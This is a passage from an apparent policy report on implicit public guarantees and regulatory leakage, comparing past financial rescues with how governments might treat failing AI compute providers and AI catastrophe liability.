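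The sponsoring bank usually promised to repurchase the paper at full value if the conduit could not find new buyers. The promise lapsed if the conduit's assets defaulted, but the contracts defined default so narrowly that the paper nearly always came due first. The bank therefore bore almost all the risk, yet regulators required at most a tenth of the capital they would have required if it had held the assets on its own books. For $1 billion of ordinary business loans, an 8% requirement would mean $80 million of shareholders' money if the bank held the loans itself, but $8 million or less if a conduit held them.

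Several patterns suggest that this saving was a main reason banks set up conduits. Large banks with less capital relative to their assets issued more of the paper. Growth stalled in 2001, when American regulators considered raising the requirement, and resumed after they decided in 2004 against a large increase. Banks based in Spain and Portugal, where the rules offered no such saving, did not sponsor conduits.

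On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest conduits paid on overnight borrowing rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December, investors had cut their holdings of conduit paper to $833 billion.

Investors expected the sponsoring banks to pay, and the banks did. Only 2.5% of the conduits' commercial paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and his co-authors estimate that the banks lost $68–204 billion, assuming that the conduits' assets lost 5–15% of their value.

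Some sponsors could not afford to honor their guarantees. IKB, a mid-sized German bank, had guaranteed a conduit much too large for it, and KfW, a state-owned development bank, led IKB's rescue in the summer of 2007. Citigroup, one of the largest American sponsors, later received $45 billion of capital from the US Treasury, although conduits caused only part of its losses. The sponsors' written guarantees had returned the conduits' risk to the banks, and the government's implicit guarantee of the banks then passed some of that risk to taxpayers.

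### Money market funds

Many of the investors in conduit paper were money market funds, which existed largely because of a limit on banks. A 1933 American law banned interest on current accounts and had the Federal Reserve cap the rates that banks paid on savings, under a rule called Regulation Q. The caps mattered little at first. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), banks could pay savers 2.5% in 1936, when short-term government debt paid under 0.25%. By 1966 that debt paid nearly 5%, which gave savers a reason to move their money out of banks.

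A money market fund pools savers' money, buys short-term debt with it and pays them the market rate of interest. It keeps the price of each share at $1, so an investment feels like a deposit. The first fund opened in 1972. Banks complained about the competition, and in 1980 Congress began to phase out the caps on savings rates instead of extending them to the funds. The funds survived the end of the caps that had helped them grow, as the outside firms in Britain had. Their number rose from 90 in 1980 to 649 in 1990, according to Federal Reserve History's *Money Market Mutual Funds* (2025).

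The $1 price gives investors a reason to leave quickly if they suspect a loss, because the first to leave get a full dollar and the rest share what remains. For decades, the financial companies that ran the funds usually covered losses, although no contract required it. A Boston Fed report, *The Stability of Prime Money Market Mutual Funds*, found that 78 of 341 funds received a total of at least $4.4 billion in such help between 2007 and 2011. Without it, at least 21 of them would have "broken the buck", meaning their shares would have fallen noticeably below $1.

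In September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, held $785 million of debt from Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that had just gone bankrupt. The manager could not cover the loss, and the fund's shares fell to $0.97. Investors withdrew $439 billion from money market funds, including safer ones, within about three weeks, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*. The funds stopped buying commercial paper, which large companies relied on for short-term borrowing.

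On September 19 the Treasury offered to guarantee investors' existing balances in any fund that paid a fee and was still worth at least $0.995 a share. New money did not qualify, because officials feared that savers would withdraw their bank deposits to get the guarantee. A fund that used the guarantee had to close, so its parent company had a strong reason to cover small losses itself. The programme protected $3.2 trillion and ended a year later without paying a claim. The Federal Reserve also lent to banks that bought commercial paper from the funds.

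Investors had expected the parent companies to pay, and in most funds they did, but only a government guarantee stopped the run. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2009) described the $1.2 billion in fees as a healthy return for taxpayers. That result depended partly on luck, since officials had at first projected losses of $2.5 billion, about twice the fees collected. Congress's oversight panel for the rescues said that a private insurer would have charged more and that investors would now expect the government to step in again.

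Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, claims that the funds panicked and demanded a bailout. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, disputes this and maintains that they never asked for support. Even if ICI is right, taxpayers are still at risk, because a government that fears the consequences of a collapse may step in without being asked.

To prevent a repeat, Congress barred the Treasury in October 2008 from using the same money to guarantee the funds again without congressional approval. When another run began in March 2020, Congress temporarily lifted the ban. The Treasury did not bring back the guarantee, but the Federal Reserve again made loans to support the funds.

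### Chinese trust products

China capped each bank's total lending and, from 2010, restricted bank loans to some industries, including property. Trust companies, which raise money from wealthy investors and lend it out, were exempt. By 2020 they managed 20.5 trillion yuan, about a fifth of China's annual output. Banks often supplied money to the trusts to reach borrowers they could not lend to directly.

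The prospectuses stated that returns were not guaranteed. Allen, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit guarantees and the rise of shadow banking*, report that investors still expected the trust company, its shareholders, the bank that sold the product or the government to make up any shortfall. Because of this expectation, investors accepted lower returns when the trust company was larger, when the state controlled it or when one of the five biggest state-owned banks sold the product. When the guarantee looked strong, returns also depended less on the borrower's risk, so investors were paying less attention to the loan itself.

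In the basic version of their model, investors want an extra return of

y = pπδ / (1 − pπ),

where p is the chance that the project fails, π the chance that the trust company then cannot or will not pay, and δ the share lost. With p = 4% and δ = 50%, investors want about 2.1% if nobody would ever rescue them, and about 1.0% if π is 50%. The difference is close to the 1% that the simpler formula gives.

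In January 2014, a 3 billion yuan product called Credit Equals Gold No. 1 was about to default. ICBC, the state-owned bank that had sold it, had no legal duty to repay investors. Malay Mail (2014) reported that the trust company announced a deal days before the deadline but did not disclose the source of the money. Global Finance's *Eleventh-Hour Rescue for Shadow-Banking Product* relays a Financial Times report that the buyer was Huarong, a state-owned manager of bad debts, using a loan from ICBC. Investors got their principal back, but IBTimes UK reported that their return for the final year was 2.8%, down from 10% the year before.

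Allen and colleagues see some benefit in these guarantees. A trust company that expects to cover bad loans has a reason to check borrowers carefully. Because the promise is unwritten, the company can stop paying in a general crisis rather than risk bankruptcy. The trusts also lent to private firms that state-owned banks neglected. After the government banned implicit guarantees on new products in 2018, trust companies with weak guarantees cut the size of their loans to private borrowers by more than half. The argument is less convincing where the public owns the guarantor, and state-owned firms control 53 of the 68 trust companies.

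Since the ban, investors have had to accept large losses. Sichuan Trust announced in 2020 that it could not repay 25.3 billion yuan. AP (2024) reported that some of its investors were retirees who had thought trusts were as safe as banks. A company backed by the provincial government offered to buy their claims at a discount of 20–60%, according to Yicai Global's *China's Financial Regulator Approves Sichuan Trust's Bankruptcy Reorganization Plan*. About 95% accepted, and some told AP they did so under threat of a larger loss.

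The Chinese trust company Zhongrong, which had managed about $108 billion, became insolvent. Bloomberg's *China Trust Giant's Collapse Leaves Wealthy Investors Reeling* (2025) treats this as confirmation that Beijing would not bail out the industry. In late 2025, Huaxin became the third trust company to enter court-led proceedings, according to Caixin's *Another Chinese Trust Firm Enters Bankruptcy Restructuring* (2025). A government can weaken an implicit guarantee, as China's did, but this took years, and public money still reduced some of the losses.

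### When the firm is in another country

Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, began offering online savings accounts called Icesave in Britain in 2006 and in the Netherlands in 2008. Because it operated through branches, Iceland supervised it, and Iceland's deposit insurance was supposed to protect each saver up to about €20,900. When Iceland's main banks collapsed in October 2008, the insurance fund had far too little money to compensate the more than 400,000 Icesave customers.

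The host governments paid instead. Britain repaid its retail savers in full, and the Netherlands covered up to €100,000 per saver. They asked Iceland for nearly €4 billion, the part its deposit insurance should have covered. Icelandic voters rejected repayment deals in 2010 and 2011, and in 2013 a European court ruled that the Icelandic state did not have to pay. By early 2016 the sale of Landsbanki's assets had repaid the principal, but for more than seven years Britain and the Netherlands had carried the risk for a bank they did not supervise.

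In 2013 US regulators said that their new rules for swaps (contracts in which two parties exchange payments linked to something such as interest rates) would cover foreign affiliates whose trades an American parent guaranteed. Several large American banks responded by dropping the guarantees for affiliates, many of them in London, which meant that trades between those affiliates and non-American customers could escape many of the rules. Nobody yet knows who would pay if one of these affiliates failed.

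Customers kept trading, perhaps because they believed the parent would pay anyway to protect its reputation. They may also have trusted the affiliates' own capital and the collateral behind the trades. No large affiliate of this kind has failed since. But losses at a foreign office have reached American taxpayers before. In 2008 the US government rescued the insurer AIG, largely because of contracts its London office had sold. The government's commitments eventually reached $182 billion, and it later recovered the money with a profit.

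### Firms that governments let fail

Amaranth, a hedge fund in Connecticut, lost more than $6 billion in 2006, mostly in a few weeks of betting on natural gas prices. JPMorgan and another hedge fund, Citadel, took over its energy trades, and Amaranth's investors bore the loss, with little disruption to markets.

Long-Term Capital Management, another hedge fund, had lost less in 1998, about $4.6 billion, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its creditors together, more because of how far the losses could spread than because of their size. The fund had borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its capital and had contracts with many of the world's largest banks, so a sudden failure could have hurt all of them. Fourteen banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion of their own money.

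The cryptocurrency lenders Celsius, Voyager and BlockFi went bankrupt in 2022. They had taken customers' coins and lent them out for interest, much as banks do with deposits. Celsius owed its customers about $4.7 billion. Voyager had told customers that federal deposit insurance protected them, until regulators ordered it to stop. Many of the customers were ordinary savers, but no government repaid them. Banks had lent little to these firms, and few businesses outside cryptocurrency depended on them.

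A different kind of cryptocurrency firm did benefit from a rescue a few months later. Circle, which issues a digital coin meant to be worth exactly $1, had $3.3 billion of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank when that bank failed in March 2023. The coin fell below 90 cents, then recovered after the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits. Officials were trying to stop a run on banks, but the guarantee also protected Circle, which was not a bank, because it was a depositor.

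### What makes a rescue likely

After a firm fails, a government has to weigh the cost of a rescue against the damage from refusing one. Suppose a rescue would cost $5 billion and a refusal would cause $50 billion of damage elsewhere. Even a government that had sworn never to pay would be tempted to, and lenders who foresaw this would have treated the firm as guaranteed all along. The damage is greater when losses spread to other firms and when nobody can quickly replace what the failed firm did. The threat to refuse is credible only if the government can bear that damage, both politically and economically.

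| Case | Could losses spread? | Was there a quick substitute? | Could the government credibly refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British fringe banks, 1973–75 | Yes, to recognised banks | Few for property developers | No | Support for 26 firms, 8 of which later failed |
| US money market funds, 2008 | Yes, to other funds and large companies | No | No | Public guarantee and loans |
| Icesave, 2008 | Yes, through runs on other banks | Yes | No | Savers repaid, bank closed |
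| Sichuan Trust, 2020–24 | To some extent | For most borrowers, probably | Partly | Most investors lost 20–60% |
| Amaranth, 2006 | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Investors bore the loss |
| Cryptocurrency lenders, 2022 | Mainly to similar firms | Yes | Yes | Customers bore the loss |

Icesave does not quite fit this pattern, because savers could easily open an account elsewhere. Britain did not need to save the bank, but it was trying to prevent runs on its own banks that same week, and leaving Icesave's savers unpaid would have made that harder. A lack of substitutes therefore matters most for whether a government saves the firm, since it may repay customers even when it is willing to let the firm fail.

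These judgments are easier to make afterwards, and the famous cases make rescues seem more common than they are, because few people remember the small firms that failed without one. Comparing similar firms at different times is more informative. In 1994 a small American money market fund, the Community Bankers U.S. Government Fund, also fell below $1 a share. Its investors lost money, but no wider run followed and the Treasury offered no guarantee. By 2008 the funds were much larger, companies depended on them for daily borrowing, and Lehman's failure had already frightened investors.

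The chance of rescue in the formula can therefore rise as a group of firms grows. If lenders put that chance at 10% for a small newcomer, the guarantee in the earlier example is worth 0.2% of the firm's debt a year. If they raise their estimate to 80% once the firm and its competitors have become hard to replace, the guarantee is worth 1.6%, or $16 million a year on each $1 billion of debt. The subsidy is largest for the firms whose failure would do the most damage, and a regulator who waits for firms to become important before acting will find it harder to refuse them.

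## Whether new AI providers would be rescued with public money

If an AI provider grew because of a cap and later failed, a government would have to decide whom to help. It could keep the service running, or compensate people the provider had harmed, without repaying the provider's lenders.

### Four kinds of support

A government could repay an AI provider's creditors, mainly to protect the banks, insurers and pension funds among them, whose losses could spread to the rest of the economy.

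Paying only to keep the service running can cost much less. When Carillion, a company that cleaned and maintained British hospitals, schools and prisons, collapsed in January 2018, the British government paid its staff to keep working while other contractors took over. The National Audit Office estimated that this would cost £148 million. The government left shareholders and lenders to bear their losses. A government could similarly pay a data centre's electricity, wages and rent until a court found a buyer. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts can hold about 70,000 H100s, which cost around $1.8 billion new. Its electricity costs about $5 million a month at seven cents per kilowatt-hour.

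Governments might also compensate the victims of a disaster if the AI provider that caused it could not afford to. Or they might support a company because they want its products made domestically, even if its failure would hurt few others. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, a struggling chip maker, for roughly this reason.

### How newer providers borrow

Google and Microsoft can pay for many data centres out of their profits. CoreWeave and Fluidstack, which rent AI computing power to other companies, are much younger and have to borrow. They can pledge their chips as collateral, as CoreWeave did for a $2.3 billion loan in 2023. Suppose a provider buys $1 billion of chips with a $700 million loan that it repays evenly over five years. After two years it owes $420 million. If it then fails and the chips sell for half their original price, the lender gets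 all its money back. If many providers fail together and the chips sell for only 30% of their original price, the lender loses $120 million.

A provider often rents its data center from a developer under a lease of ten years or more. The developer then borrows against the promised rent, with much of the money coming from private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders that negotiate loans directly with borrowers. The developer often sets up a separate company to own the site and owe the debt. In *Data Centers*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues that such arrangements increase borrowing and make the risks harder to see, while protecting the credit ratings of the large technology companies that want the computing power.

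Lenders are wary of relying on rent from a young company, so a richer company that wants the data centre built may guarantee part of the provider's income or debts. Nvidia did this for CoreWeave in September 2025. Verdict reports that, under an initial order worth $6.3 billion, until April 2032 Nvidia must buy any data-centre capacity CoreWeave cannot sell, provided CoreWeave meets delivery and service standards. According to Converge Digest, either company can end the agreement if the other breaks it or enters insolvency proceedings that remain unresolved after 90 days. The agreement protects CoreWeave against a shortage of customers, but its creditors may not be able to count on Nvidia's purchases once CoreWeave is bankrupt.

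Other guarantees cover the future value of buildings and chips. Fortune (2026) describes "residual value guarantees", under which a technology company that leaves a data centre pays the landlord if the building has lost too much value. If the company guaranteed a value of $800 million and the building was worth $500 million, it would owe $300 million. Chip makers also often guarantee the future value of chips that AI companies use as collateral, according to a Federal Reserve study published in November and reported in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026).

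*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the Fed's totals for these promises at seven large technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and Oracle. The companies had signed leases worth about $1 trillion on data centres they had not yet started renting. They also had more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a customer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The Fed cautions against comparing these totals directly with debt, because they count future payments at full value. At an interest rate of 5%, a payment of $1 billion due in ten years is worth about $610 million today.

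Some guarantors also invest in the companies they support, which spend the money on the guarantors' chips or computing power. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such "circular" deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) puts them at about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If one of these companies failed, its guarantor could lose an investment and a customer and have to honour a guarantee at the same time.

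All these guarantees are private and explicit, because a contract names the company that has to pay and sets the conditions. Lenders who accept Google's guarantee rely on Google's profits and don't need to expect government help.

### If Fluidstack could not pay its rent

In August 2025, Fluidstack agreed to rent more than 360 megawatts of data-centre space in western New York from TeraWulf, which also mines bitcoin. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) values the leases at about $6.7 billion over ten years and reports that Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of what Fluidstack owed. In return for supporting the first two leases, Google received the right to buy about 41 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each.

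TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes a standard version of the contract for those two leases. What Google owes depends on when Fluidstack becomes insolvent or stops paying rent.

| When Fluidstack fails | What Google must do | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the building is ready | Nothing, because the guarantee has not started | TeraWulf and its lenders |
| In the first six years, with at least half the planned equipment installed | Pay the overdue rent and take over the lease | Mainly Google, until the lease ends or Google uses a right to leave early |
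| After six years, or with less than half the equipment installed | Take over the lease or pay a capped fee | If Google pays the fee, TeraWulf's shareholders first, then its lenders |

If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can also cover the rent and postpone the decision.

Suppose demand for AI computing collapses in the eighth year, when the site's owner, a TeraWulf subsidiary, still owes its lenders $2 billion. Google decides it doesn't want the space and pays a $1.2 billion fee into an account agreed with the lenders. If the lenders receive all of it, the subsidiary still owes them $800 million. If the empty site then sells for $1 billion, the lenders are fully repaid and the subsidiary's shareholders share the remaining $200 million. If it sells for $500 million, the lenders lose $300 million and the shareholders get nothing. Google becomes one of those shareholders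 when it pays the fee. Its stake equals the fee divided by the cost of building the site, which would be 30% if the site cost $4 billion.

The contract doesn't involve taxpayers. Google could easily pay the whole $3.2 billion, since Alphabet earned more than $100 billion in 2025. But a guarantee can leave much more of the risk with others. For a later Fluidstack project in Texas, Paul, Weiss reports that Google guaranteed $1.3 billion of a $9.5 billion commitment, or about 14%, compared with 48% in New York. If demand failed at the Texas site, its owners and lenders would depend much more on finding a new tenant.

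### The dispute over a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could guarantee borrowing for AI infrastructure. She said a guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against the same assets (Dataconomy, 2025). Suppose lenders would advance 60% of the cost of a $10 billion data centre without a guarantee and 85% with one. The owners would need $1.5 billion of their own money instead of $4 billion, and taxpayers could lose money if the data centre turned out to be worth much less than it cost.

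Friar withdrew the suggestion later that day. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. ITPro reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said governments should not pick winners or losers. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five leading AI developers and that others would replace any that failed. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed officials told reporters a backstop was not being considered.

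OpenAI did want other public help, and in late October it had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. A tax credit costs the government money whether or not the company succeeds, but its cost is easier to predict than a loan guarantee's.

Sacks's argument is sound if the surviving developers have enough computing power to take on a failed competitor's customers. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, goes further and argues that no technology company is too big to fail, because failure is a normal part of the industry. Neither argument covers lenders. A government could be willing to let an AI developer fail but still worry about an insurer that had lent to dozens of data centres.

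American officials have since paid more attention to that risk. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an interagency working group on AI in December 2025. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in January asked the group to investigate AI debt formally and to compel companies to provide financial data. The Fed's November report was the first in at least two years to include a section on borrowing for data centres. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said that month that its staff had begun modelling what would happen if AI boomed or disappointed. These steps could help officials foresee a crisis, but none commits the government to a rescue or rules one out.

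### How AI debt reaches banks and insurers

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities, according to the Fed's report. That figure greatly overstates what banks could lose if newer providers failed, since it includes lending to some of the world's most profitable companies. Other investors hold much of the riskier debt, and Lichtenberg lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds among them.

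Banks can still lose money indirectly. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* points out that banks lend to private credit funds and take the funds' loans as collateral. Pension funds and insurers supply most of the money that the credit funds don't borrow, so they would usually take the first loss if a data centre defaulted.

Official tests suggest that banks could withstand an AI downturn. The IMF modelled a recession caused by slower AI progress and trouble in bond markets, and found that banks as a whole kept solid capital. But banks with 22% of the world's bank assets ended up with weak capital, up from 18% in the 2025 test, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *IMF警告全球金融风险升高 AI市场调整与网络攻击成隐忧*. *Stress in global private credit markets*, a European Central Bank study by Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, found that financial institutions in the euro area had limited direct exposure to private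 credit, but that insurers and pension funds faced a larger risk if trouble spread to the bonds and shares they own.

Fed governor Michael Barr is also less worried about direct losses, because debt still funds a limited part of the AI boom. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that he sees more danger in hedge funds that have borrowed to buy shares and might have to sell them quickly if prices fell.

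The Bank of England sounds more concerned about the connections between companies. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble is becoming more likely to spread. It estimates that the largest cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. This is broadly consistent with the Fed's $3 trillion, which leaves out ordinary debt, although the two central banks may not have counted the same companies.

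Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that private credit funds are becoming more selective about AI projects. Fortune (2025) warned that many data-centre loans would need refinancing within three to five years, when credit might be scarcer. Even a provider that has plenty of customers and can pay its interest every month may fail if it can't replace a large loan when it falls due.

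The private guarantees could make a downturn milder or worse. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports the Fed's view that the largest companies might absorb the losses and protect everyone else. But those companies could also lose much more than their published debts suggest. If a downturn forced several guarantors to pay at once, a weaker one might need help itself, as the German bank IKB did in 2007.

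To stop losses from spreading, a government could also support the lenders and let the AI provider go bankrupt. Some public support of this kind already exists. In the United States, state guaranty associations protect life insurance customers up to a limit when their insurer fails. Other insurers pay for this, but many states let them deduct the cost from their taxes over several years. Taxpayers could therefore cover part of an insurer's losses on data centres without anyone announcing a rescue.

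### Why most providers could fail without a rescue

A bankrupt provider leaves behind chips and buildings that others can use. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which the Fed compares with today's investment, ended in many bankruptcies of this kind. WorldCom, which owned much of the American internet's cable network, went bankrupt in July 2002 with more than $100 billion of recorded assets. Its network kept running, and the company left bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI. Its lenders and shareholders took heavy losses, and the government did not repay them.

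Some data-centre debt also has a large margin of safety. bespokeinvest's *Tracking Data Center Debt* counted 26 issues of bonds backed by data centres in a year, worth $17.5 billion in total. The average loan was slightly more than half the property's value, so property values could fall by almost half before a typical lender lost money. However, these bonds are a small part of AI borrowing, and they are safer than loans for unfinished data centres because the buildings behind them already have paying tenants.

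Customers can often leave quickly too, especially people who use chatbots. A company that rents chips from one provider can move its work to another with spare capacity, though transferring data and adapting software may take weeks.

Character.AI, whose age limit sent some teenagers to smaller apps, shows that a service can survive its owner's bankruptcy. The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, but the service kept running. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, with a bid of more than $32 million, about 3% of the earlier valuation. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. The company said user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

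No government had much reason to rescue Character.AI, because few businesses depended on it and users had many alternatives. Governments would find it harder to let a provider fail if it ran software for hospitals or banks. The Bank of England notes that financial firms increasingly rely on the same AI technologies and providers, so a sudden shutdown could disrupt many of them at once. Even then, the government could pay to keep the service running without repaying the provider's creditors.

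### Paying for a catastrophe

Bankruptcy is less useful when a provider owes money to people it has harmed. Suppose an uninsured developer with $5 billion in assets builds an AI system that causes $100 billion of damage. The victims can recover at most 5% of their losses from the developer, and they will probably ask the government for the rest. The developer also has less reason to prevent the disaster, because others would bear $95 billion of the damage.

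The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large reactor's owner now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the extra cost. The law limits the industry's total liability to about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything above that.

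Making the owner liable for everything does not necessarily protect taxpayers. TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima nuclear plant, had unlimited liability under Japanese law for the 2011 disaster. It could not afford the compensation, so the government provided money for the payments and in 2012 took control of the company with a ¥1 trillion investment. TEPCO also supplied Tokyo's electricity, which gave the government a second reason to keep the company operating.

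Many American insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so Congress agreed the next year to share large losses with them. Under the 2019 renewal, an insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant types of insurance. If total losses exceed $200 million, the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums and $700 million of claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. The government can later recover some of its money through charges on policyholders.

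*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters too large for private insurers and require developers to pay it a fee based on the risk they create. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk. If they put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000 a year, the fee would be $100 million, rising to $1 billion if they put the chance at one in 1,000.

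The fee would give developers a reason to make their systems safer before anything went wrong. But experts disagree greatly about AI's worst risks, so the fee would depend heavily on whose estimates the government used. And money could not compensate anyone for a disaster that killed most people.

Altman had also called the government a likely insurer of last resort, in an interview published on the day of Friar's remarks. He later said he meant disasters such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, not failed investments in data centres, and that he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. Of the four kinds of support, governments would find paying for such disasters the hardest to refuse, because the victims would have had no say in the risk.

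Migration could make the problem worse. If a cap moved work from a company with $500 billion of assets to one with $500 million, the new provider could pay only a thousandth as much after a disaster. Domestic insurance requirements might also not apply to it.

### How a cap would change the chance of rescue

A halt on new data centres would make existing ones more valuable, so their owners would be less likely to fail and easier to replace if they did. But a halt would also weaken Sacks's argument that competitors could take over. Suppose one provider serves a fifth of all customers and the others have 10% more capacity than they need. If that provider shut down, its competitors could take on only 40% of its customers, and they could not build data centres for the rest. The government would then have a strong reason to keep the failed provider's data centres running until somebody bought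 them.

Owners of half-built data centres would be worse off, because they would have debts but no rent. Google's guarantee for TeraWulf, for example, starts only when the building is ready. Chips bought for those sites might also lose value if the law barred owners from installing or exporting them. The owners could argue that the government had caused their losses and should compensate them. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion because it had sped up the closure of their nuclear plants. Exempting data centres already under construction would avoid most such claims but would reward developers for building early, as the corset rewarded banks for growing early.

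A licensing system could create an implicit guarantee too. The superintelligence bill would require AI companies to have federal charters, and lenders might treat a charter as a sign that the government would not let the company fail. Britain's fringe banks benefited from a similar misunderstanding when a government department certified them without supervising them. Officials could reduce this risk by stating in the law that a charter does not guarantee government support. However, China's experience with trust companies suggests investors may not believe this until some lose money.

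If providers moved abroad, different governments would have reasons to cover different losses. Banks in Singapore or insurers in the United States might bear the losses of a provider in Malaysia, and their governments would have to decide whether to help them. Malaysia would have little reason to repay foreign lenders, but it might have reason to help its state-linked electricity company, which could be left with power lines and generating capacity it had built for the data centres.

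American customers of a failed Malaysian provider might ask the US government to keep the service running. The government could offer money, but a Malaysian court or the provider's creditors might control the machines. It would probably be easier to help important customers, such as hospitals, move to another provider. After a disaster, the victims' own government would probably pay first, as Britain and the Netherlands did for Icesave's savers. It would then try to recover the money from a company that might have no assets in the country.

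Some governments already own AI providers. In 2025, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created Humain, which builds data centres and develops AI. Lenders could reasonably expect the Saudi government to support Humain for strategic reasons, so it could borrow cheaply and take on more of the work that an American cap displaced.

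## How rules can follow activity that moves

If developers evade a cap by moving to unregulated providers, lawmakers can extend the cap to more firms and places, ask other governments to apply it, or control the chips that every large developer needs. Governments have tried most of these remedies in banking, trade and arms control.

### Activities and whole groups

A rule that covers only one type of firm sends business to other types, which a rule can avoid by covering the activity itself. When higher capital requirements applied only to American banks, non-banks took over part of their mortgage business. But since 2014, federal rules have made nearly every mortgage lender check that borrowers can afford their repayments, so non-banks cannot win customers by skipping the check.

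Regulators then have many more firms to supervise, and lenders start to test the definition of the activity. The mortgage rule exempts loans for business purposes, so a loan to a landlord buying a house to rent out can fall outside it. The superintelligence bill also regulates an activity, so developers would have a similar reason to test its threshold.

A rule has to cover the whole corporate group to reach a developer's foreign offices. Bank regulators learned this from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which divided its business between companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands so that no regulator saw all of it. Regulators in several countries closed it in July 1991 after discovering a huge fraud. The next year the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed that each international bank's home regulator should supervise the whole bank,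 and that other countries could turn away a bank without such supervision.

Under group-wide supervision, a bank with £80 billion of business loans at home and £20 billion in a foreign subsidiary faces its home country's capital requirement on all £100 billion, so moving loans between the two does not lower the requirement. Britain could not have stopped its leakage this way, because the branches that took over lending belonged to foreign parent companies. The United States is better placed, since most of the AI developers it would cap have American parent companies.

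Lawmakers also have to define which companies belong to a group. In 2013 American banks escaped new rules on swaps by dropping their guarantees of foreign affiliates. Three years later the US swaps regulator wrote a collateral rule that covered any foreign swap dealer whose results an American parent included in its accounts. A bank has to give up control of a subsidiary to remove it from its accounts, whereas it can drop a guarantee by changing a contract.

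The blacklists kept by BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, named more than 3,000 firms, but a listed firm could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed firms. According to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates*, this probably raised the number of restricted firms to tens of thousands, and exporters had to find out who owned their customers. A company with 49% listed ownership was not covered, although BIS advised exporters to be careful with such buyers.

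The administration suspended the rule after six weeks, for one year from November 10, 2025, as part of trade negotiations with China, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). During the suspension, BIS could still list subsidiaries one by one. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its main blacklist. But listing firms by name is slow when smugglers can set up new ones.

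The November 2026 remote-access rule covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers of any nationality that train or provide models for Chinese companies.

Even a cap on a whole corporate group would not cover an unrelated foreign rival, or an American developer's minority stake in one. Lawmakers can restrict such stakes separately. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained above 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule does not cover investments in the Gulf or South-East Asia.

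### Reciprocity

If a country's rule cannot reach foreign firms, those firms' home regulators may agree to apply it. The Basel III agreement on bank capital does this with the countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that banks must hold when credit is growing dangerously fast. Each country sets a buffer rate for loans made there, and foreign regulators apply it to their own banks' loans in that country, up to 2.5% of risk-weighted loans. Following a higher rate is optional.

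Each bank's buffer is an average of the national rates:

b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

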